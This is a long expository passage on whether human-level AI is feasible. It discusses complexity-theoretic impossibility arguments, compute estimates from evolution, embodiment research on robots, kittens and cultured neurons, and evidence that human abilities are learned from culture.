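Suppose a fast learner for AI-by-Learning existed. One could run it several times on these samples, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour, then test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if not, there is almost certainly none. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such learner exists. Like most intractability results, the proof depends on assumptions that computer scientists widely believe but have not proved.

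Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems built within the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They draw the same conclusion about single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also don't think engineers could learn the mind piece by piece, because engineers who could also combine the pieces tractably would have solved the whole problem.

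### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof uses D for two things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one produced by a cipher. A learner might succeed on human behaviour but fail on ciphers. Such a learner could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to the contradiction.

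Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would equally imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

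Human behaviour has much structure that a learner could use. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities at several scales. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs because their design suits those regularities, although no design suits every possible distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that no design suits human behaviour well enough. That may be true, but showing it would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

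This objection defeats the theorem as a claim about human-level AI. The theorem still shows that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues are also wrong to describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty. They reason that Dr Ingenia has perfect data and real engineers don't, but they also made her task harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution.

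A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable, since people can encipher messages by hand. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps. If the data leave out both the steps and a secret key, no learner could succeed. But a human observer without the key could not predict the ciphertext either, so the example does not show a gap between people and machines.

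The theorem's low bar is another difficulty for its supporters. Language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance, so at least this part of human behaviour is not as hard to predict as a cipher's output. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their result is about how the computation required grows as situations become more complex, and that it allows success in simple ones. But they would then need evidence that it does grow this way for human behaviour.

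Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-level intelligence is tractable. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his reply in 2026. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, he adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here, or computer scientists are wrong to believe that some problems are infeasible to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

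Evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, though, so van Rooij and colleagues could accept that it produced human cognition and still deny that training on such examples would do so. Guerzhoy's argument is more effective against the broader claim in their abstract, that creating systems with human-level cognition is intractable by any method. But a process that is tractable in the mathematical sense can require far more resources than anyone has.

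### The cost of repeating evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, and that a typical one performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s, roughly as much as a tiny worm does. Over the roughly one billion years since the first neurons, this adds up to around 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra called this figure the evolution anchor and gave it only a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

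Engineers would probably need much less computation than evolution used. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and most of the computation took place in small creatures that were not becoming more intelligent. An animal's success or failure at breeding also carries almost no information about which of its neurons worked well, whereas the standard method of training a neural network calculates how to adjust every connection after each batch of examples. Engineers can also study brains and use what people have written, which evolution could not do.

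However, the anchor is not a strict upper bound. It counts what happened inside nervous systems but not the bodies, weather and predators that tested them, which a simulation would also have to model. As Chalmers conceded, evolution may also have been very lucky, in which case a second attempt might take far longer.

Training runs have grown quickly since Cotra wrote. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much in 2025. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's total. At the same rate of growth, training runs would take over twenty years to reach it, but the energy supply would fall short long before then. On H100 chips, the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 7×10²⁸ joules, or more than 600 million years of the world's current electricity use. Even at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, that much computation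 would take about 90 years of the world's current electricity use.

If human versatility could come only from a search as long as evolution's, people could not realistically find it. But systems trained with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used can hold conversations and write working programs, which is evidence that many abilities don't require such a search. Their developers did build on evolution's results, however, because they used text from people whose brains had already evolved.

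## The view that intelligence needs a body and a world

The figures that Carlsmith and Takahashi give for the brain's computation include only what happens inside the skull. Some philosophers, roboticists and psychologists think that human abilities also depend on embodiment, which means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts on its surroundings. They make three claims, which have different consequences for a copy of a person's brain running on a computer without a body.

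- The *developmental claim* is that a system needs a body to become intelligent. A copy of an adult's brain could still think, since the original had already learned what its body could teach it, but a copy of a newborn's brain would never learn to think.
- The *shared-work claim* is that the body and its surroundings do part of the work whenever a person acts. A copy of an adult's brain would then lack some of the adult's abilities from the start, because the brain never had them on its own.
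- The *data claim* is that a body is one useful source of information among several. A copy of a newborn's brain might learn slowly without one, or learn some things badly, but text, images and recordings could make up for part of the loss.

Only the shared-work claim contradicts premise 4, that ability follows from the computation alone. The other two are about how a brain comes to perform the right computation. The three claims are easy to confuse with one another and with claims about consciousness. For example, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) lists embodiment among the problems that developers must solve before language models can reach the human level, but partly defines embodiment as the ability to have subjective experiences.

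### Skilled coping

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had wrongly assumed that people act by applying rules to facts. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that people mostly deal with their surroundings through bodily skills that they can't put into words. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart used driving as an example. A learner changes gear at the speed the instructor named, whereas an experienced driver changes gear when the situation requires it and often can't say what the cue was.

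Rules also lead to a regress like the one Jaeger and colleagues later described, because a program needs further rules to determine which rules apply. Dreyfus thought that a body prevents this. People see a chair as something to sit on because they get tired and their knees bend, without having to store its use as a fact.

This was a powerful criticism of the programs of 1972, in which programmers wrote the rules and facts by hand. It applies less directly to neural networks, which learn from examples. Any set of examples is consistent with many generalisations, and in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus wrote that he thought a network would generalise in the ways people find natural only if it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. This is a version of the developmental claim. The claim would be false if a network could learn people's sense of what is similar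 and relevant from what they write and do. Language models have learned enough of it to discuss chairs sensibly without having been tired, though discussing chairs is not the kind of skill Dreyfus cared about most.

### Using the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought AI researchers should have started with movement and sensing rather than reasoning. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and only some 450 million more to reach people. He inferred that moving around and sensing a changing world is the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do that.

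Brooks built his robots in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each connected sensors to motors directly, and a higher layer could override a lower one. No part of the robot held a map or made a plan. Brooks argued that it was better to use the world as its own model, since a robot can use its sensors to check whether a doorway is clear.

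His student Jonathan Connell built a robot called Herbert that collected drink cans from offices. One routine steered the wheels until a can was in front of the arm, but it sent no message to the routines that controlled the arm. Those routines monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped. Anyone who copied only Herbert's circuits would miss the link between steering and reaching, because the link ran through the robot's movement. Herbert is a very simple case of the shared-work claim.

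The approach works best when the robot's sensors can detect everything relevant. It is less useful for decisions such as whether to buy bread on Saturday before the shops close for a holiday, because sensors can't detect the consequences of an action that hasn't been taken yet. Brooks left open how complex behaviour could become without a central model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives a reason to expect a limit, since it shows that agents competent at long sequences of sub-goals must have learned a model of their environment.

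### Legs that almost walk by themselves

In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard collected cases in which a well-chosen body makes control easier. For instance, a hand with soft fingertips can hold a glass without calculating its exact shape, because the fingertips mould themselves to it. Pfeifer and Bongard call this morphological computation.

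Walking is the best-measured case. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or controller. Gravity supplies the energy, and the legs swing forward like pendulums. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005), by Steve Collins and colleagues, describes similar machines with small motors added so that they can walk on level ground. It compares robots by cost of transport, the energy a walker uses divided by its weight and by the distance it covers.

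| Walker | Total cost of transport | Mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell robot, based on passive walking | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Honda's Asimo, a conventional humanoid (estimates) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |

By this measure, the Cornell robot used about a sixteenth of Asimo's energy. Its control was also very simple, mostly pushing off with one ankle when the other foot touched the ground. A related robot from MIT could learn to walk in under 20 minutes because its legs needed little correction. But Asimo could climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could do little except walk forward. The Cornell robot's legs could handle some disturbances without any response from a controller, but only the kinds their designers had in mind.

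The robot Asimo also walked, so the right body isn't necessary for walking, but it reduces the energy and control that walking requires. A copy of a person's brain would be used to controlling that person's legs, and would at first send the wrong commands if connected to Asimo's.

The roboticist Oliver Brock thinks that the contrast between brain and body is a mistake. In *Intelligence as Computation* (2024), he argues that both compute, in different ways, and that they share nearly all the relevant work. The retina, for example, processes an image before the rest of the brain receives it. Brock fully accepts that intelligence is computation. He considers his claim about shared work compatible with functionalism, since a functionalist can say that what matters is the organisation of the whole system and that the system includes more than the brain.

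### Learning from one's own movements

The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser argued for the developmental claim in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), which draws six lessons from babies. In one study they describe, researchers gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque containers to play with at home. A month later, the babies had to get a toy out of a transparent box with an opening on one side. Babies of that age usually reach straight for the toy and hit the plastic. Those who had played with opaque containers did the same, but those who had played with transparent ones quickly found the opening. These babies had learned about transparent surfaces by handling them, without being taught.

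In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) tried to separate acting from merely seeing. They used ten pairs of kittens and raised most of them in darkness for the first 8 to 12 weeks. Each pair then spent three hours a day on opposite sides of a small carousel inside a striped cylinder. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same thing.

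After about ten days, Held and Hein placed each kitten on a narrow platform over a sheet of glass, with a shallow drop visible on one side and a deep one on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the passive ones chose a side roughly at random. The passive kittens also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed both tests.

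The passive kittens had bodies and had seen almost everything that the active ones had, but they had not seen the view change as a result of their own steps. The experiment is evidence that kittens need to control what they see to learn to guide their movements by sight. It provides no evidence about abilities that don't involve moving, and the quick recovery suggests that the passive kittens had missed a few days of practice and suffered no lasting harm.

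### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested how feedback affects a much simpler system. They grew mouse or human neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a version of the arcade game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells according to the ball's position, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular pulse. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. Kagan and colleagues expected the cells to change their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

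The analysis compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. Over 399 sessions, the cultures hit the ball more times in a row in the last fifteen minutes, and none of the controls improved. The controls included dishes without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle that a computer moved at random. The human cells started out worse than the dishes without cells and ended up better.

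A further 486 sessions tested three kinds of feedback. One group of cultures received the regular and unpredictable stimulation. A second group received a pause without stimulation instead. In the third, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. All three groups received signals about the ball's position, but only the first group improved during a session. The improvement did not build up over the three days of testing.

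Like the kitten experiment, this is evidence that feedback matters as well as information. It is weaker in one respect, because none of the three conditions gave a culture the same stimulation as a playing culture but no control over the game, which was the situation of the kitten in the basket. The "body" was only a line that moved up and down on a screen. If that was enough for living neurons to learn something, it supports the view that a simulated body would be enough.

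The paper caused a dispute, mostly over its wording. In March 2023, thirty neuroscientists wrote in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, that the work had provoked a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, and accepted that they had left out some earlier work. Their original definition required only that a system respond to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert described the results as interesting but simple circuit responses. Kagan told Scientific American that the cells were very far from an actual brain and showed no signs of consciousness. They improved only slightly, and at a single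 game, which is a long way from task versatility.

### A network that moves a simulated rat

Diego Aldarondo and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, asked how closely the brain's activity fits the body it controls. They filmed rats moving freely and reconstructed their postures in three dimensions. They built a rat's body in a physics simulator, with 38 actuators in place of muscles, and trained a neural network to make the simulated body copy the recorded movements. The network had to find the forces that would produce each movement, accounting for the weight and momentum of every limb.

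Aldarondo and colleagues had also recorded neurons in two regions of the real rats' brains that help control movement, the motor cortex and the deeper striatum. The network's internal activity predicted the activity of these neurons better than joint angles, joint speeds or any other measured feature of the rats' movements did.

The match in activity suggests that these regions solve the same problem as the network, and that problem depends on the body's mechanics. A copy of the rat's brain would then contain a solution fitted to one body. The match doesn't establish that the network works as a rat's brain does, since different mechanisms can have correlated activity. The result is also encouraging for anyone who wants to give a copied brain a simulated body, because a model with rigid bones and simple actuators was realistic enough to produce the match. We can't infer anything from it about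 parts of the brain that are less involved in movement.

### People who cannot move or see

If children had to explore with their own bodies to become intelligent, those who can hardly move should do badly on tests of reasoning. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, often so early that the child never walks. Arpad von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease. Their average IQ was about 110, no lower than that of their unaffected siblings or of other healthy children. Few children with the most severe form lived to school age at that time, so the study provides little evidence about them.

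Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested a more specific idea, that people understand others' movements by simulating them with their own motor system. They studied five people born with missing or very short arms, who recognised and anticipated other people's arm movements as well as people with typical arms did.

Adults who lose the use of their bodies are better evidence about the shared-work claim. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. His body did almost none of the work of composing the book, though he could no longer do physical tasks such as making tea. A copy of an adult's brain with only a text connection might be in a similar position.

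All these people could sense their surroundings, however, and most could move a little. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, knows of no case of a person born without any working senses, including those that sense the body itself, and thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think. So the evidence from disability counts heavily against the idea that children need normal limbs to develop intelligence, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that a human brain needs some connection to the world to develop it.

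Studies of blind people show what can be learned without one of the senses. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and the neuroscientist Marina Bedny, reported that sighted adults and adults blind from birth largely agreed about animals' size, shape and texture but agreed less about colour. If blind people simply memorised what others say, one would expect more agreement about colour, since sighted people often mention it. The blind participants seem to have worked out much of an animal's appearance from its kind, for example by inferring that a bird has feathers.

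A later study from the same group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), tested what people know about why things have the colours they do. Sighted and blind participants both judged that two lemons or two stop signs are likely to be the same colour, but that two cars are not. They also made similar judgements about invented objects they had never heard of. Blind people can therefore acquire a theory of colour and apply it to new cases, even if they are less sure what colour a particular thing is.

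### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers asks whether thinking requires having had senses. He imagines "pure thinkers", which can think but have never sensed anything. A simple one might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a thinker seems conceivable, and Chalmers infers that it is possible unless some hidden feature of thought rules it out.

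He then considers candidates for such a feature. Each has a strong version, which applies to all thinking, and a weak version, which applies to some. For example, it is plausible that some thinking involves the body, but much less plausible that thinking about arithmetic does. Only the strong versions would rule out pure thinkers, and he finds none of them convincing, though he calls his arguments far from conclusive.

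A pure thinker could think about logic, causes and itself, and form hypotheses about the structure of the world, but it could not fully grasp what red or loud means, or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could also read and write, it could learn about particular people and substances, much as people learn about historical figures from books. Chalmers notes that studies have found that language models' internal arrangement of colours and directions is close to that of models that also process images, and that adapting a language model to control a body takes surprisingly little training. He suggests that text may already supply much of the background that Dreyfus thought came from embodied life.

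This is a good reply to the claim that a machine without senses can't think. It is less relevant to task versatility, because people do more than think about primes, and a machine that can't ride a bicycle or find its way around a kitchen has a narrower range of abilities than a person. Chalmers shows at most that a machine without a body could have part of a person's range.

### What language models learn about flowers

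Researchers can measure how much a system can learn about bodily experience from text alone. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 English words. Some questions, such as how exciting or pleasant a flower is, did not directly concern the senses or movement. Others asked how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or through actions of the hand or torso. The human answers came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and one with 3,500. The models at first answered some questions by pointing out that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing.

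They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. For each model and each kind of rating, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 cases for features unrelated to the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the model agreed less. The same was true in 4 of 24 cases for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those cases involved GPT-4.

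GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. Their advantage over GPT-3.5 and PaLM was greatest for features connected with vision, which suggests that the images helped. This is only an association, because the companies disclosed too little about the training to isolate the effect of the images. The models also date from 2023, though Xu and colleagues report that the later DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4.

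These results support the data claim. Text is a poor source of information about some features of human concepts, and adding another source seems to help. Xu and colleagues add that the models needed vastly more text than any person encounters, so language is an inefficient way to learn even where it is enough. But rating words is a different task from dealing with the things they describe, and a model that misjudges how strongly people associate shouting with the mouth might still give good advice on how to shout across a valley.

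Further training can also close part of the gap without giving the model a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of some words and tested it on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the similarity between the model's pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the similarity for English words to 0.58 and improved the ratings for movement, although the Dutch data covered only the senses. However, training in a question-and-answer format barely helped the model to produce ratings, so what it learned may have been tied to the form of the task. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so the model was learning from bodily experience at second hand.

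### A simulated body and world

The standard reply to the embodiment view is to give the copied brain a simulated body in a simulated world, as researchers have already done with models of fly and worm nervous systems. This answers the developmental claim well, because the kittens needed to see the view change as they moved, and a simulation can provide that. A simulation can also answer the shared-work claim if it includes whatever the body contributes. For walking, this means the weight and swing of the legs, which programs like the one behind the virtual rat simulate on ordinary computers. The contribution of hormones, the heart or the gut is much less certain. A brain that never got hungry or tired might pay attention to different things, and it is unclear how detailed a model of the body would have to be to prevent this.

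Dreyfus had considered the reply in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). He wrote that programmers would have to model a cultural background and a body very much like a human one, with its needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving. He thought there was no chance that anyone would ever manage this. His objection concerns what people have the knowledge and resources to build, so it doesn't establish that machines are inherently limited. His prediction is also only about modelling a human being in detail, and a machine with a very different body and needs might be as versatile as a person.

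On this reply, the embodiment view is partly right, because more than the brain must be copied. Takahashi would have to add to his materialist standpoint that the machine must be connected to a suitable body and surroundings. This addition doesn't support the upper-bound view, since bodies and surroundings are physical too.

The world is harder to supply than the body. A simulated engine block will crack a simulated coconut only if the programmers have modelled how hard both are. A system trained in such a world could become very good at handling it and still meet things outside that the programmers left out. Task versatility is supposed to cover this kind of distribution shift. Engineers can avoid the problem by connecting the machine to cameras and motors in the real world, as the builders of household robots do, but then it can't learn faster than real time and its mistakes break real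 things.

A simulated childhood for a copy of a newborn's brain would also have to include somebody to talk to. Two of Smith and Gasser's six lessons are that babies learn from other people and that they learn a language.

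## The view that human capability is mostly learned

Children learn many of their abilities from other people. Nobody is born able to read, and people in some societies never learn to count. Some psychologists think that children also learn from their culture how to imitate, use language and reason about other minds, and that the brain's initial structure supplies little more than the means of learning these abilities. If so, a machine with the same initial structure as a human brain would at first lack most of what makes adults versatile.

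### Cognitive gadgets

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes defends the boldest version of this view in her 2018 book, which she summarises in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019). A cognitive gadget is a specialised mental mechanism that people inherit through social interaction rather than genetically. On her account, culture supplies ways of thinking as well as things to think about.

Heyes's model case is reading. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved specially for it, yet skilled readers have brain mechanisms dedicated to print. She thinks that imitation, language and mindreading (working out what others think and feel) came about in a similar way.

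She thinks babies inherit a genetic "starter kit" much like a chimpanzee's, with some improvements. Humans are friendlier than other apes and pay more attention to faces and voices from birth. They also have more working memory and self-control, and are probably quicker to learn which events go together. These differences help children learn from adults, which is how they acquire their other abilities.

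Imitation illustrates how this could work. A boy who copies a man standing with his hands behind his back can't see his own hands, so something must connect the sight of the posture with the movements that produce it. Heyes argues that children learn such connections by watching themselves move, looking in mirrors and having adults imitate them. She cites evidence that adults, who don't usually imitate robots, imitate one as much as they imitate people after a short training in which its movements coincide with their own. She also cites a large study of newborns that found no imitation of any of the 11 gestures it tested. The robot result shows that experience can change imitation in adults, but not that experience creates it in babies.

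### What reading does to the brain

In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school as children. The second group let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

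The participants looked at faces, houses, tools, chequered patterns and strings of letters. In better readers, the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, responded more strongly to letters. Differences in reading skill accounted for about 47% of the variation in this response. The increase also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. In good readers, written sentences activated many of the same language regions as speech.

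In people who couldn't read, the patch responded to faces and tools, among other things. In readers, the surrounding area responded slightly less to faces, although the places that responded most to faces were just as active as in non-readers. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that reading partly takes over tissue that evolved to recognise other shapes.

The study compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned to read, so some differences could have causes other than learning to read. For instance, certain responses to faces and houses varied more with whether participants lived in the town or the country than with how well they read. The study is still good evidence that a cultural invention can give the adult brain a new specialised region. But it also gives some support to Heyes's critics, because reading uses the same patch of cortex in every culture, which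 is hard to explain unless the brain's initial layout makes that patch especially suitable.

### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Gordon (2004, *Numerical Cognition Without Words*) tested seven of them, though most of the data came from four men. He laid out up to ten objects and asked participants to put down the same number of batteries.

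Gordon's participants were fairly accurate with up to two or three objects and much less accurate with more. When they only had to place one battery opposite each of his, they were right about 75% of the time even for the largest sets, but in some harder versions they were never right for those sets. Their wrong answers were still reasonable estimates. The standard deviation of their responses was about 15% of the number of objects, or just over one object in a set of eight, which is about as good as American students' estimates. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities of even four or five.

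In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues repeated the tests with 14 Pirahã adults, using spools of thread and balloons. The results depended on whether the participants had to remember anything.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Put one balloon opposite each spool | 54 of 56 |
| Match a row of spools after the experimenter hid it | 24 of 56 |
| Match spools that the experimenter dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

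Frank and colleagues infer that the Pirahã understand what it means for two sets to be exactly equal, but have no tool for keeping an exact quantity in mind. The researchers suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) report that English speakers perform like the Pirahã when something stops them from counting. Their brains are still those of people who grew up with numbers, so the result suggests that counting itself makes much of the difference.

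Researchers still dispute the results of the easiest task, in which participants only have to line objects up. Later tests among the Pirahã again found errors with more than three objects. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* describes work by Pitt and colleagues with the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose language has number words that not everyone knows. People who could count only to about 20 tended to switch from exact matching to estimation above the highest number they could count to. By contrast, *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* discusses Indigenous Australian children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne on tasks with exact quantities, but relied on the objects' spatial arrangement.

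People can handle exact quantities without number words, but most need some learned technique for large ones. A technique such as counting lets a person run a shop or divide an inheritance without any change in the brain's basic design.

### Learning that others can be wrong

The ability to understand that someone else can have a false belief may also be learned, though this is less obvious. The best-known evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a sign language after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils' version had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and pupils who arrived later learned a richer version.

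In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested members of both groups with picture stories that required little language. In one, a boy puts a toy under a bed and leaves, and his brother moves it. Participants had to complete the story by choosing the correct picture, which showed the boy looking under the bed. The later group did better despite being about ten years younger. Heyes argues that if people figured out how minds work by introspection or by testing private theories, the older group's ten extra years should have put them ahead.

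Pyers and Senghas also followed the signers for two years. Those in the first group who began to use more signs for mental states improved on the test. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between groups, because the same people changed. But the samples were small, and new signs probably came with better conversation in general, so we can't tell whether the vocabulary alone caused the improvement.

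Other studies of deaf people have had similar results. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied adults who had never learned a shared sign language and used gestures of their own. A lifetime of watching other people interact had not been enough for them to understand that people can hold false beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* discusses deaf children of hearing parents. These children often learn language late, and they also understand false beliefs late, even in tests with hardly any words. Their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences like "she thinks that the toy is in the box" predict how well they do. Language therefore seems to help children develop the ability as well as understand the question.

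### Core knowledge

Heyes's opponents think babies start with much more. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants have *core knowledge*, a small set of inborn systems for representing things like objects, places, approximate numbers and other agents. In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues played newborns sequences of either a few sounds or three times as many. The babies looked longer at a picture when the number of items in it matched the number of sounds. They were at most a few days old, so their parents had not taught them this.

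This result fits the Pirahã studies, in which people without number words still estimated well. Approximate number seems to be inborn and exact number mostly learned, so whether "number" is innate depends on which kind is meant.

Core knowledge of minds is more contentious. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a woman who had put a toy in one box and had not seen it move to another. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box where the toy now was, as if they expected her to act on her false belief. If they did, the ability to understand beliefs can't come from conversation about minds. Heyes replies that infants may have a separate, faster mechanism, or may only respond to features such as colour and movement. Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing infant results of this kind, so these results are weak evidence that the ability is inborn.

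The evidence from twins is equally unclear. Heyes cites a study of five-year-olds in which identical twins were no more alike in mindreading than other twins, which suggests that genes contribute little to the differences between children. But in 1999 Claire Hughes and Alexandra Cutting had attributed about two-thirds of the variation among three-year-old twins to genes. Neither result settles where the ability comes from, because twin studies measure the causes of differences between people, not the causes of traits they share. For example, most people with fewer than two legs lost one through illness or accident, but having two legs isn't learned.

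Heyes is least sure about language. She calls herself an outsider to that field. She finds the cultural theory better supported but doubts that evidence can still resolve the dispute. The Nicaraguan case illustrates the difficulty. It supports her view of mindreading, but linguists such as Steven Pinker have used it to argue for an inborn capacity for language, because children developed a grammar that no adult had taught them.

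### Growing up with too little care

In 2000 Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 children from Romanian institutions, aged roughly six months to two and a half years. The children had food and shelter but little attention from adults. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families recruited by the project, while the other half at first stayed in the usual care.

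At four and a half, the average IQ was 73 in usual care, 81 among the fostered children, and 109 among a comparison group who had always lived with their own families. At 18, the participants whom the project had assigned to foster care were still about nine points ahead of the usual-care group (Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues, 2022).

Foster families were assigned at random, so the difference between the first two averages is good evidence that care affects intelligence. The much larger gap between both groups and the comparison group is harder to interpret, since the children in institutions may have differed from others at birth. They also lacked affection, play and stimulation, so the study can't isolate the effect of lacking culture. It does show that a human genome and a living human brain don't guarantee ordinary human abilities.

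### Why the genome can't list the brain's connections

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues for the importance of inborn structure. He bases his argument on a calculation that at first seems to favour learning, which compares the size of the human genome with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections.

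The genome has about 3×10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and can therefore store two bits, so the genome can hold at most

2 × 3×10⁹ = 6×10⁹ bits.

Zador takes the brain to have about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To name the neuron at the far end of a connection, a list must pick out one of 10¹¹ possibilities, which takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. The whole list therefore needs

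37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7×10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The true gap is larger, because the list leaves out the strengths of the connections and the genome has to specify the rest of the body too.

By contrast, the genome of the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could in principle specify every connection in the worm's nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing the connections at just over eight bits each takes about 58,000 bits, and the genome can hold some 200 million. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

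Zador concludes that the human genome must contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. A rule can be far shorter than a description of what it produces. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. The calculation therefore excludes an arbitrary plan that specifies each connection separately, but elaborate inborn abilities remain possible as long as a compact set of rules can generate the circuits behind them.

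Many animals have abilities they don't need to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. Many human abilities probably combine inborn structure with learning. For example, babies can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

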